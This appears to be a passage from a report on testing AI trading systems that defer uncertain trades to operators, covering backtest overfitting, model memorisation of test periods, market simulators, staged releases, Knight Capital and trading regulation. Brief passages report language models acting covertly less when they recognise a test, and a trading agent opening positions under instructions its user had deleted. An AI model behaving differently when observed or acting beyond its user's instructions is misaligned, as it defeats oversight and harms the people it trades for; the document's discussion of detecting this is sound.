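Suppose a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years, with normally distributed returns. If it was the only strategy the firm tried, the test gives more than 0.999. If it was the best of 100 independent trials that differed only by chance, the expected best ratio is 1.13. The strategy's ratio is about 0.82 standard errors above that ((1.5 − 1.13) / 0.45), so the test gives 0.79. To reach the usual standard of 0.95, the strategy would need a ratio of about 1.9. The 0.79 means that a strategy with a true ratio of 1.13 would score below 1.5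 in 79 percent of samples, not that this strategy has a 79 percent chance of having skill.

The result depends on an accurate count of the trials and of how many were effectively independent. *VST* (2026) reports a Sharpe ratio of 0.71, the median of the top 20 out of 852 candidate portfolios. According to the paper, the search inflated this figure, but treating all 852 as independent would make the correction too large. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) instead uses an estimate of the effective number of independent trials. One way to estimate this number is to group strategies whose returns move together and count the groups.

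Dehkordi and colleagues logged 545 trials before evaluating their strategies. The highest deflated Sharpe ratio in the test was 0.024, for a strategy with an ordinary ratio of 1.50 after costs. That is far below 0.95 because the best of 545 useless strategies would, on average, reach an ordinary ratio of about 4.1 over seven months by chance. This correction for the number of trials is probably too strict here, since many of the trials used only 2025 data and could not have inflated results from 2026. But a milder correction would have done little to strengthen the evidence, because the strategy with the highest ratio held one share on each side on only a handful of days, and all the other main strategies lost money after costs.

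Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, instead test how the firm chooses a version. The firm keeps the daily returns of every version it tried and cuts the history into, say, 16 blocks. It picks 8 blocks, finds the version that did best on them, and checks how that version ranks on the other 8. It repeats this for all 12,870 ways of picking 8 blocks from 16. The probability of overfitting is the share of these splits in which the chosen version ranks below the median on the other blocks.

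If no version has any skill, the probability is about 50 percent, since the winner on one half of the data is equally likely to rank anywhere on the other. A value of 5 percent would mean that the best version usually stays among the better ones, though all of them may lose money. The value can also be near 50 percent when 20 thresholds are all equally good, in which case it doesn't matter which one is chosen. The method also uses later blocks to choose versions for earlier ones, so it can supplement a walk-forward test but not replace it.

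### When the model has read about the test period

Even with point-in-time data, a test of a language model can leak future information. If the model's training text runs to 2025, it may include reports of how a company's shares reacted to news in 2023. When a firm tests the model on 2023 data, a correct forecast may come partly from those reports.

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five published trading agents on Nasdaq-100 shares before and after the end of their model's training data. The model, GPT-4o, has training data up to October 2023. The first test covered the middle two quarters of 2021 and the second the last two quarters of 2024. The market rose by between 13 and 14 percent in both periods, but the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51 to 62 percent lower in the later one, and their returns were 50 to 72 percent lower.

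Two periods with similar market returns can still differ in other ways, such as which shares rose. A strategy without a language model, run on the same two periods, would have shown how much of the drop was due to the market. Three other experiments in the paper point more directly to memory:

- Three language models answered 2,000 questions about market events between January 2022 and June 2023, such as a share's closing price on a given day. Average accuracy was between 85 and 93 percent, depending on the type of question.
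- The researchers altered the agents' inputs, for example by removing important news or replacing prices with a random walk. The agents kept the same prediction in 69 to 82 percent of cases. An agent that nearly always recommends buying would do this too, so memory is only one explanation.
- Two small models received extra training on data that included the test period. Their accuracy on that period rose from 52 to 72 percent and from 55 to 77 percent, while accuracy on unseen data fell by about a fifth.

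For a system that defers, the leak also affects the threshold. Suppose a firm tests a model on 1,000 past signals, 200 of which were in its training data. The model gives those 200 a score of 0.90 and is right on 190. Of the other 800, it scores 100 above 0.80 and is right on only 52. With a threshold of 0.80, the backtest shows 300 trades, of which 81 percent are right, for an average gain of 4.1 basis points under the earlier formula of 20p − 12. In live trading, where no signals come from the training data, the system trades an eighth of them, is right 52 percent of the time and loses an average of 1.6 basis points per trade. The backtest would make deferral look unnecessary, because the model's scores seem to predict when it is right.

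Hiding company names doesn't solve the problem, because models can often still identify the company from other details. Dehkordi and colleagues removed names, tickers, people, dates and price moves from news, then asked models to pick the company from four of similar size in the same sector. The commercial models were right 62 to 74 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for a guess based only on how much news each company usually gets. A drug approval or a number of stores can be enough to identify a company.

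However, a model can recognise a company without remembering its returns. Restoring the company names raised one model's rank correlation with share moves only from 0.026 to 0.029. A language model whose training data ended in April 2024, before any of the test data, also did much worse in 2026 than in late 2025. Memory therefore can't explain every failed backtest.

The older problems of short tests and few shares can be just as serious. Li, Kim and colleagues list earlier evaluations of trading agents, including one that covered three shares over three months. Their framework, FINSABER, covers 2004 to 2024 and includes delisted companies and trading commissions. They used it to retest two agents, FinMem and FinAgent. FinMem's published Sharpe ratio for Tesla over six months was 2.68, but a rerun over the same period gave 0.40 with GPT-4o and 0.93 with a smaller model. The table shows average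 Sharpe ratios over the two decades for shares picked at random from the S&P 500 and for recent winners.

| Strategy | Random shares | Recent winners |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| ARIMA, a standard statistical forecast | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| FinAgent | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| FinMem | −0.25 | 0.03 |

FINSABER doesn't remove the language models' memory of the period. Li, Kim and colleagues argue that any such memory would have favoured the agents, which still did worse than buying and holding. That is a good argument against these two agents, but both used models that are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would do.

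The safest test uses only data from after the model's release. Dehkordi and colleagues have registered such a test on news published from October 22, 2026. But distinguishing a true Sharpe ratio of 1 from zero by two standard errors takes four years of data, and the firm will probably have replaced the model several times by then. A shorter test can still reveal a large loss of accuracy, because a firm makes many forecasts each year.

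### Orders the market never saw

Recorded prices don't react to the simulated system's orders. In a simple replay of the earlier 1,000-share purchase, the system buys every share on offer up to $100.10. A second later, the recorded book still shows the same offers, because in reality nobody bought them, so the system can buy them again. A more careful replay removes the shares already bought, but it can't show whether sellers would have raised their prices or other traders would have followed. The larger the firm's orders are relative to the market, the less a replay can establish. Simulated markets in which other traders react are one way to address this problem.

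### Answers the operator never gave

Past data are much better for testing abstention than deferral. If a system skips a small trade, the recorded prices still show roughly what the trade would have earned. The result of deferring the trade depends on what an operator would have decided, and the data don't include that decision because no operator was asked.

The firm then has to assume an answer, and that assumption can determine the result. Suppose a backtest has 1,000 signals. The system trades 300 by itself and gains an average of 1.2 basis points each, or 360 in total. It drops 500 and defers 200 to an operator who takes a side, answers at once and costs 0.5 basis points per question. Under the earlier formula, each deferral is worth 20h − 12.5 basis points, where h is the operator's accuracy on these cases.

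| Assumed operator accuracy | Total from 200 deferrals | Total from the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 700 | 1,060 |
| 70% | 300 | 660 |
| 62.5% | 0 | 360 |
| 52% | −420 | −60 |

*Sums over all signals, in basis points of a single order.*

Every row uses the same prices, model and threshold. Deferral nearly doubles the profit when operators are 70 percent accurate, but turns it into a loss when they are 52 percent accurate. Both figures can be true of the same operator, as in the earlier example where the operator did worse on hard cases. A firm that used the average accuracy from its log would expect to make 660 basis points but would lose 60. It should at least report the accuracy above which deferral raises profit, which is 62.5 percent here, and explain why it believes its operators exceed it.

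Real logs help only for the kinds of cases that operators received. If the old threshold was 0.60 and the firm wants to test 0.70, it has no operator answers for signals scored between the two, because the system traded those without asking. People's answers can also change with how the system asks, as they did in the Serengeti experiment.

Asking operators to judge old cases today fills some of the gaps, but like the language models, they may remember what happened. A trader shown a bank's shares in March 2023 may remember that several US banks failed that month. Removing names and dates again helps less when the event is distinctive. The trader also has no money at stake and no other work waiting.

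A better source is a small random sample from live or simulated operation. If the system sends an operator 5 percent of the signals scored between 0.60 and 0.70, whatever the current threshold, 1,000 such signals produce 50 answers. Fifty is well short of the 150 or so needed to distinguish 70 percent accuracy from the break-even rate, but it would probably be enough to reveal an operator who is right only half the time. Each answer requires a review and adds some delay, and the firm has to start collecting answers before it needs them.

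Delay is easier to study with past data. The firm can rerun the backtest with every deferred order filled at the price five, ten or twenty minutes later, using response times measured on its own desk. This shows how much of each price move is left when the operator answers, provided the firm's order is too small to move the price.

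## What can a simulated market and a staged release show?

A simulated market can show how other traders react to the system and how operators answer it, which past data cannot. Other programs trade against the system, and the designer can add an operator who is slow, wrong or absent. But the responses are only as realistic as the programs that produce them, and the test covers only the software the firm includes. A careful firm therefore moves from simulation to live trading in steps, replacing one more simulated part with a real one each time.

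### How a simulated market works

In an agent-based market simulator, each trader is a separate program with its own cash, holdings and rules. Byrd, Hybinette and Balch (2019), in *ABIDES*, describe an open-source simulator that can run tens of thousands of these traders. The exchange is another program, with message formats modelled on Nasdaq's. A trade happens like this:

1. A trader's program wakes up, asks the exchange for current prices and chooses an order.
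2. The simulator adds the trader's thinking time and the time the message needs to reach the exchange.
3. The message waits in a queue sorted by delivery time, to the nanosecond.
4. The exchange matches the order as a real one would, and sends confirmations, which also take time to arrive.
5. Other traders see the new price when they next ask for it, and may change their own orders.

Slippage needs no formula here, because other orders trade while a message is on its way.

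The simulator also keeps a clock for each program and holds back new messages while a program is busy. This makes it easy to add an operator. If the operator program takes 30 seconds per review, it handles two requests a minute and the rest wait. The operator has to be a separate program, or the trading system would freeze during each review. The firm also has to program the order of the queue, since ABIDES handles messages due at the same instant in arbitrary order.

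In the ABIDES market simulator, a firm can run the same day twice, once with deferral and once without, and compare the results. This is impossible in a real market, where nobody can both place an order and not place it. Two ABIDES runs with the same settings and random seed are identical. Each trader also has its own stream of random numbers, so a change in one trader's behaviour doesn't alter the others' random numbers.

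Pairing the runs also saves computing time. If profit has a standard deviation of s in each version and the paired results have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference is

2s²(1 − ρ).

With ρ = 0.9, this is a tenth of the variance for unrelated runs, so the firm needs a tenth as many runs for the same precision. The correlation will be lower if the system's orders are large enough to make the two markets diverge.

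*How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019) used ABIDES to compare a plain replay of past data with an interactive market, using the same data and trading programs in both. A firm can run the same comparison on its own system. If a strategy makes money in the replay but not in the interactive market, its profit probably depends on offers that would have disappeared once other traders reacted.

### The other traders

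The simplest traders follow fixed rules. *Explaining Agent-Based Financial Market Simulation* (2019) covers two kinds that come with ABIDES. "Zero intelligence" traders have a private estimate of the share's value and ask for a random profit margin on top. "Heuristic belief learning" traders use recent orders to estimate how likely an order at each price is to trade.

Their estimates are based on a fundamental value, which moves at random, with occasional large shocks, but drifts back towards a long-run average. If a shock pushes the value $2 below its average and half the gap closes every 20 minutes, the expected gap is $1 after 20 minutes and 25 cents after an hour.

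This assumption can bias a test of what to do when the operator doesn't answer. If price falls usually reverse, holding the shares will look better than selling half of them. The firm should also simulate falls that don't reverse. One way is to have ABIDES take the fundamental value from real market data instead.

Newer simulators are faster or have more complex traders. *KineticSim* (2026) speeds up the calculations with graphics processors, but it doesn't yet support continuous trading, in which orders match as they arrive, so it can't measure what an operator's delay costs in such a market. *JaxMARL-HFT* (2025) uses graphics processors for large simulations in which many high-frequency traders learn by trial and error.

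Language models can simulate traders who react to news. In *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025), the language model supplies the intention to trade and fixed rules set the order's price, because the designers considered language models weak with numbers.

Written personality descriptions do not reliably control simulated traders. In *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two existing simulators, StockAgent and TwinMarket, five descriptions of an investor, from bold to very cautious, and kept everything else the same. In five of the six combinations of simulator and investor type, at least one step toward caution led to larger orders. The average order from StockAgent's value investors rose from 0.26 to 2.10 percent of their wealth between the second most cautious description and the most cautious. A firm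 that wrote "be careful" into its simulated market makers could not rely on them to withdraw in a crisis.

Cao and colleagues' simulator, SUM, uses a language model to interpret the news once for each type of investor. Explicit formulas then turn each interpretation into orders, using a number that represents each trader's caution. Orders shrank with each increase in that number. Adding traders didn't reliably make the market more realistic. In a six-day test on five Chinese shares, SUM's error in tracking the real index was 22.2 points with 500 traders and 33.0 with 1,000, based on one run each. Cao and colleagues state that they have not validated SUM for predicting market impact.

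### Checks on realism

The usual check compares the simulated market with a real one on statistics such as the spread, the volatility and how often large price moves follow each other. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which ran all its tests in ABIDES, calls for a simulator that closely matches the particular asset's spreads, volatility and returns before anyone uses the results in a real market.

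Good statistics don't guarantee that prices react properly to an order. A replay of real messages has nearly perfect statistics and no reaction at all. Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, therefore tested the reaction directly. Their five main simulators are neural networks that learned from Nasdaq data to generate the next order message, much as a language model generates the next word. The researchers inserted a large order, split into 100 child orders, and measured how far the price moved. In real markets the move roughly follows a square-root law:

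price move = Y × σ × (Q/V)^δ, with δ about 0.5,

where σ is the daily volatility, Q the size of the order, V the day's volume and Y a constant of about 0.5. An order four times as large therefore moves the price about twice as far. If δ were 0.9, it would move the price three and a half times as far.

| Measure | Real markets | Five simulators, AMD shares |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent δ | About 0.5 | 0.66 to 0.93 |
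| Constant Y | About 0.5 | 2.2 to 8.6 |
| Price move left some time after the order ends, as a share of its peak | One half to two thirds | 0.88 to 1.36 |

The simulated price overreacted to the order and then failed to recover. Only one model had a value below 1, but its price drifted even without an order, so its fall isn't evidence of a recovery. The other four stocks showed the same pattern. Four simpler statistical simulators reacted too little, with large orders for AMD shares having almost no measurable effect.

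The realism statistics did not reveal these errors. Simulators with better statistics tended to be further from the square-root law on Microsoft shares but closer to it on Alphabet shares. Nigmatulin and colleagues tentatively attribute these errors to the models' short memory, since a price can return to its earlier level only if the model still has that level in its input.

This error affects tests of deferral. If a system buys half of a large order and then pauses for a review, part of the price rise it caused would fade during the pause in a real market, and the second half would cost less. In these simulators the price would stay up, so the test would overstate the cost of the pause. A firm should repeat its tests with weak, normal and strong price reactions, and trust a conclusion only if it holds for all three. Software faults, such as an order that stays open after it should have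 lapsed, are easier to test for because those tests don't require an accurate price reaction.

### Testing the deferral path

The test should cover the whole system, including the operator. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for any AI agent whose work people partly review. The firm sets a reliability target, uses one set of cases to find the rule that meets it with the least human review, then freezes the rule and tests it on new cases. The method was tried on 750 questions about hospital records. Two models working alone were right 72.8 and 72.5 percent of the time. To reach 76 percent with human help, the first needed review of 39.2 percent of cases and the second only 29.6 percent. The second model's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

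Chatrath and colleagues also explain when a firm can run such a test on saved records alone. If a person only accepts or corrects a finished answer, the firm can replay old cases under a new rule. If the person's involvement changes what happens next, the firm has to run or simulate the process again. Trading is usually the second case, because a review delays the order and changes the position the system holds when its next signal arrives.

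Five scenarios cover the main ways the deferral path can fail:

| Scenario | What the test changes | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Bad data | The price feed stops, or reports a price of −1 | The system blocks the affected orders and sends one alert |
| Liquidity collapse | Most market makers withdraw within a minute | The system cuts or stops its orders, and none trade at absurd prices |
| Burst of requests | 150 requests arrive in 15 minutes | The largest risks come first and outdated requests lapse |
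| Absent operator | Nobody answers, including during a half-finished order | The default action runs within its size limit and a deputy gets a call |
| Wrong approval | The operator approves an order 100 times too large | A hard block stops it |

The scenarios should also run together, because a real crisis can combine them. A replica of the 2010 flash crash, for example, would include a liquidity collapse, doubts about the data and a burst of requests. The firm should separately test approvals that arrive close to an order's deadline. If an order lapses after ten minutes, the firm should simulate approvals one second before the deadline, exactly at it and one second after, to check that a late approval can't release an order the system has already cancelled or replaced.

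Four measures make the results comparable:

- **Deferral rate:** requests divided by all decisions, calculated separately for each scenario.
- **Response time:** the time from the request until the system receives the answer.
- **Loss while waiting:** for a purchase, the price at the answer minus the price at the request, times the quantity. For a sale, the sign is reversed.
- **Orders left open:** the number and value of orders still in the market after the system should have filled or cancelled them.

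The figures have to include unanswered requests. Suppose an operator answers 40 of 100 requests, with a median response time of two minutes, and the other 60 lapse after ten minutes. The median across all 100 is then at least ten minutes. If the price rises while a purchase request is waiting and the request then lapses, the firm has missed a gain rather than paid more, so it should report the missed gain separately.

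If a system handles a scenario correctly in all 100 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be about 3 percent. A system that fails 3 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of passing 100 runs in a row. More runs reduce this uncertainty, but only for situations the designer thought of.

A simulated operator tests the software and the queue. To test judgement, the firm has to have its real operators work in the simulated market at normal speed, on their usual screens. They will probably be more alert than on a normal day, because they know it is a drill.

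An AI agent may also behave differently in a test. In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that some language models were less likely to act covertly when their reasoning identified the situation as a test. That work did not involve trading, but a simulated market contains many clues that it is a test, such as invented company names. A firm can remove the obvious clues and then compare the agent's deferral rate in simulation with its rate on live data. If the rates differ, the cause may be different market conditions, so the firm should also replay recorded live data in the simulator and check whether the agent makes the same decisions as it did live.

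### Five steps to live trading

In the first step, only the trading software is real. Each later step adds something that the firm had to assume before.

| Step | What becomes real | What it can reveal for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The trading software | Faults in the deferral path during rare events |
| Paper trading | Current prices and news | Forecasts that fail on new data, and late data |
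| Running beside the live system | The firm's servers, positions and operators | Faulty installations and slow answers from busy operators |
| Small live limits | Orders, trades and money | Actual slippage, unfilled orders and orders the exchange rejects |
| Wider limits | Orders large enough to move prices | The firm's own market impact |

In paper trading, the system receives live prices but trades with pretend money. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, compared this step with those before and after it. They backtested 32 methods on ten cryptocurrencies for 2025, then ran 14 of them in the practice market of the exchange OKX from June to September 2026. Eight of the 14 were machine-learning methods, which had all made money in the backtest, but only two of them did in paper trading. The other six, most of them based on language models, had all lost money in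 the backtest but made money in paper trading, during which Bitcoin rose 30 percent.

The new market period explained part of the change, but the way orders traded also mattered. When the researchers backtested the 14 methods over the same months as the paper trading, the returns differed by an average of 6.25 percentage points. Ten of the 14 had higher returns in paper trading, so a backtest doesn't always give the higher figure.

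Four methods then traded real money for four weeks. Bitcoin gained 11.6 percent, the best method gained 3.7 percent and the other three lost money. Over those weeks, three of the four did worse live than on paper. The average gap between the intended and actual price was nearly six times as large as in the earlier paper trading, although the average delay rose only from 39 to 47 seconds. Four weeks is too short to judge the methods, but Yu and colleagues' comparison suggests that the practice market filled orders at unrealistically good prices.

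The rules of a paper-trading program can also hide risks. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe several hundred AI agents that their company runs, mostly on paper, in perpetual futures, which have no expiry date. The paper accounts left out slippage and the regular "funding" payments that buyers and sellers of these contracts exchange. When a losing position ran out of collateral, the simulation closed it about twice as late as the real exchange would have. A firm that set its loss limits from such accounts would expect too few forced sales.

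Other faults appeared only because the agents ran for months. In one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 new positions had no protective order to close them, because a request had hit a quota and the software didn't retry it. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under instructions that its user had deleted. In one set of tests, 14.9 percent of the agents' calls to other software failed even though the connection reported success. A short simulation could easily miss all three, so firms should add each fault they find to their simulated scenarios.

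Barton and colleagues also found that identical instructions produced profits that differed by about $3,500, and that starting the same agent 15 minutes earlier or later could turn a gain of $21 into a loss of $88. A firm can measure this variation by running two identical copies of its system in paper trading. If the results from two thresholds differ by less than the results from the identical copies, that difference isn't a good reason to prefer one threshold.

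Running the new system beside the live one is often called shadow running. The new system uses the firm's own servers, data feeds and current positions, and sends its requests to the operators who will handle them once it is live. A gate just before the exchange stops all the new system's orders. The firm learns whether operators answer while they have other work, and can compare each decision with what the existing system or trader did. It still doesn't learn whether the orders would have traded. Operators should know which requests are real, or they might neglect a live order.

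Once the firm trades live under small limits, its mistakes cost real money, so a separate program should enforce those limits. The firm can then measure how often limit orders placed on correct signals are filled, and how much it actually loses while decisions wait for operators.

A signal that makes money on small orders can lose money on large ones. For a share with a daily volatility of 2 percent, the square-root law with Y = 0.5 implies that an order for 0.1 percent of the day's volume moves the price by 3.2 basis points, and an order for 1 percent moves it by 10. If the order trades evenly, the average extra cost is two thirds of the final move, or 2.1 and 6.7 basis points. A signal that is right 70 percent of the time, and wins or loses 10 basis points, earns 4 on average before costs. After them, it makes 1.9 on the small order and loses 2.7 on the large one. Doubling the order limits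 at each stage raises the impact by about 41 percent, which lets the firm find the size at which the signal stops being profitable without losing much money.

### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight's failure began with an incomplete installation. The New York Stock Exchange was starting a program for small investors' orders that day, and to take part, Knight had written new code for its order router. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg.

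Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the function on its servers. Power Peg counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

From July 27, 2012, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

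On August 1, the warning emails began at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened. Other orders, meant for pre-market trading, triggered the emails, which contained the words "Power Peg disabled". After the opening, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer received the count. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete but didn't pass this on to the router.

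The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected the account to any control that could stop orders. Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened, but their screen didn't display the limits, lagged when volume was high, and gave no automatic alerts. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly identify the source of the shares.

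Knight then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, but this made things worse because new orders started Power Peg there too. The router traded 397 million shares in about 45 minutes. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 percent. Knight lost more than $460 million and later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges.

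A simulated market would probably not have revealed this fault, however realistic its traders were, because the fault lay in what Knight had installed on the eighth server. The router on a test machine with the new code would have behaved as it did on the seven good servers. Knight also installed the code gradually, but the exchange's program began on one day, so orders with the reused flag reached the live servers all at once.

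Shadow running on the production servers could have caught the faulty server if the test had reached all eight. If each test order went to a server at random, ten orders would have had a 26 percent chance of missing the faulty one, since (7/8)¹⁰ is 0.26. Getting that chance below 1 percent would take 35 orders, whereas sending one order to each server would have been certain to reach it with eight. Comparing the files on all eight servers would have been simpler still, although that can't find a mistake that is the same on every server.

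A small limit on live trading would have contained the loss. The router traded an average of about 147,000 shares a second, so at that rate an automatic limit of 100,000 shares would have stopped it in under a second.

Tests can cause losses. In October 2011, Knight used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery rehearsal. On Monday morning one of its desks was still quoting prices from that data, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system, but the SEC found that the firm did not consider more broadly whether its controls could stop mistaken orders. A firm should therefore mark test data so that live systems reject it, and check before each market opening that prices come from the live feed.

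### When to move back

The firm should write down its reasons for moving back before the release begins, because people who have worked on a system for months will be tempted to explain problems away. Some findings should stop trading the first time they occur:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The firm's records and the exchange's disagree about a position | Stop new orders, find the cause and return to simulation |
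| An order exceeds a limit or stays open after cancellation | The same |
| A position lacks its protective order | Add protection by hand, then return to simulation |
| More than 5 percent of requests go unanswered | Return to shadow running until the firm has more operators or fewer requests |
| Slippage is twice the level the firm planned for | Return to the previous, smaller limits |
| The firm changes the model, prompt, threshold or data feed | Repeat the earlier steps, starting with simulation |

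*The figures are examples. Each firm has to set its own.*

The last few findings need enough data to rule out chance. If a system makes 200 decisions a week and defers 10 percent of them on average, it will send an average of 20 requests a week, with a standard deviation of about 4 if the decisions are independent. A week with 25 requests is unremarkable, but 33 or more should lead to an investigation. If slippage has a standard deviation of 10 basis points per trade, the average over 100 trades has a standard error of 1 basis point, which is small enough to notice a rise from 2 to 4 basis points.

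Profit is a poor reason for widening the limits, because it takes years to distinguish a fairly good strategy from a lucky one. A firm can learn much sooner whether slippage, response times and errors match what it planned for. A large loss still justifies returning to tighter limits, even though it may be bad luck.

Firms also need to rehearse rolling back a release. Knight had no instructions for when to disconnect a faulty system, and its staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. Disconnecting it first would have been safer. A firm has to decide in advance who will manage any remaining positions, because restoring an earlier version of the software doesn't close them.

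## What do regulators and brokers require?

EU rules already require firms that trade by algorithm to do much of what a staged release involves, such as testing the system away from the live market and setting limits before release. People must authorise the system, monitor it and take responsibility for it, but the rules don't require it to send uncertain decisions to an operator. The firm can decide which individual trades a person sees.

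### The EU rules, article by article

The European Commission's 2017 regulation on algorithmic trading, which the industry calls RTS 6, contains the detailed rules. These articles matter most to a system that defers:

| Article | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| 5 | Have a person chosen by senior management authorise each release or substantial update, and record who made and approved every material software change |
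| 7 | Test in an environment separate from live trading |
| 8 | Set limits before release on instruments, order prices, values and numbers, positions and venues |
| 10 | Stress test every year at twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume of the past six months |
| 12 | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |
| 14 | Plan for missing staff, systems or data, and test the plan every year |
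| 15 | Block orders that break limits on price, value or volume, and cap the number of messages |
| 16 | Monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds |

Articles 1 to 27 do not require a confidence threshold, so a firm could comply with all of them using a model that produces no confidence score. The rules focus on harm to the market, whereas a small order based on an uncertain forecast mostly harms the firm that places it.

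Article 7 lets a firm use an exchange's or software supplier's test environment, but the firm stays fully responsible for the tests. Shadow running uses the live servers, so it can add to these tests but not replace them.

Doubling the recent peak in the stress tests may not be enough. The peak will be low if the past six months were calm. During the 2010 flash crash, some firms faced nearly ten times their usual volume. The two tests that Article 10 specifies also measure messages and trades, not questions to operators. In the earlier queue example, an operator who could review two requests a minute coped well with one a minute. At two a minute, the operator would have no spare time, and the queue would tend to keep growing. Article 10 covers the firm's procedures as well as its software, so a firm that defers trades should include its operators in the test.

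The closest thing to deferral in RTS 6 is the Article 15(6) procedure for releasing a blocked order, which must involve both the risk management function and a designated individual. Each use covers one trade, for a limited time, and is allowed only in exceptional circumstances.

A firm therefore shouldn't use its hard limit to trigger everyday reviews, because releases that happen every day aren't exceptional. It could, for example, send orders between $2 million and $5 million to an operator and block anything larger.

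### ESMA's 2026 briefing

Deferral still counts as algorithmic trading, so an approval step doesn't take a firm outside these rules. In its non-binding guidance of February 26, 2026, ESMA looks at whether a program has set the price, quantity or timing of the order, so a proposal to buy 1,000 shares at $100.02 is algorithmic trading even if it waits for a click. A program that only points out an opportunity is not covered as long as no algorithm executes the trade, for example when it sends a message that a share looks cheap and a trader then writes and places the order by hand.

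ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft blocks. Traders should not be able to bypass a hard block by changing its settings or splitting the order. To override a soft block, a trader should have to take an active step, such as re-entering the order's details. This is stricter than Citigroup's system, which let a trader dismiss hundreds of warnings with one click before the error that led to the bank's fines. Firms should also apply size limits to both parent and child orders, and check the running total of child orders. The last check could have stopped Knight Capital's router.

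In its briefing, ESMA considers it good practice to think about retesting after a firm retrains a model, changes a risk threshold or replaces a data feed. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. For example, a firm that lowered its confidence threshold by 0.005 a week would take it from 0.60 to 0.50 in 20 weeks. Trades at that confidence level lose an average of 2 basis points under the earlier formula of 20p − 12.

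RTS 6 doesn't mention AI, so ESMA asks national supervisors to check how firms cover AI in the annual self-assessment that Article 9 requires. The risk management function writes the resulting report and senior management approves it. A firm that defers uncertain trades to operators could use the report to record how it chose its threshold, how well calibrated the scores were and how often operators were right.

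AI-based trading is not currently a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act, so the Act's human-oversight requirements for high-risk systems don't apply to it. That could change, because the EU reviews the list of high-risk uses every year. A system that deals directly with people may already have to meet the Act's transparency rules.

### What the UK regulator found

In an August 2025 review, the FCA checked how ten firms applied RTS 6. It read each firm's latest self-assessment and supporting documents, requested data and held meetings. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran them on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm.

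Testing was less consistent. Some firms' simulations were unsophisticated or seemed to cover too few market scenarios, and some firms tested without a written policy. Better firms quickly added new periods of market stress to their test data. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the supplier's simulation tests. Those tests would leave a large gap for a firm that defers decisions to its operators, since the supplier can't know how quickly or how well they will answer.

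The FCA also found cases where the firm's list of algorithms didn't name the people approved to operate each one, or where the firm hadn't documented who owned the pre-trade controls. A firm with such gaps would have trouble deciding who should receive a deferred trade. The review mostly describes practices at "some" or "many" firms without giving numbers, so readers can't tell how common each weakness is. It created no new requirements.

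### The US rules

The main US rule on pre-trade checks is the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010. It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. Their systems must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look like errors because they have an unusual price or size or duplicate other orders. The broker must control these checks itself, with few exceptions, and its chief executive must certify compliance every year. The SEC's case against Knight was its first under this rule.

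RTS 6 covers an algorithm from testing through release and annual review. The market access rule mainly covers orders at the point where they leave the broker, regardless of who or what wrote them, so an order from a customer's AI agent must pass the same checks as one the customer typed. Neither set of rules depends on the model's confidence. FINRA, the private body that supervises US brokers under the SEC, gives the market access rule its own section in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

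FINRA has not written separate rules for AI. In the report's chapter on generative AI, FINRA's *GenAI*, it explains that its existing rules apply to any technology, including Rule 3110, which requires each broker to have a supervisory system suited to its business. In January 2026, Greg Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, reported that brokers were beginning to explore AI agents, including some that execute trades. Ruppert, who is FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, listed several risks:

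- agents that act without human approval
- agents that go beyond the authority the user meant to give them
- chains of reasoning that are hard to trace afterwards
- badly designed goals that lead an agent to harm investors or markets

Other US authorities were still asking questions in 2026. In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee pressed SEC chairman Paul Atkins for the agency's views on AI agents at brokers (Law360, *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*). On October 28, the CFTC held a forum on whether and how its rules apply when autonomous agents trade for people (EconoTimes, *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading*, 2026). At the forum, CFTC chairman Michael Selig promised a "grounded" approach (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*) and asked who is accountable for what an agent does (EconoTimes, *CFTC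 Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents*, 2026).

### AI agents in customers' accounts

Professional traders and most financial firms are still cautious about AI agents, as St. Clair's report and the Bank of England's survey showed. Brokers for individual investors have moved faster. Inskip (2026), in *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading*, tested 14 US brokers and found that seven had launched official connections for AI agents, all in 2026. They use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an AI model use external services.

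| Broker | Who releases an order by default | Limits on the agent |
|---|---|---|
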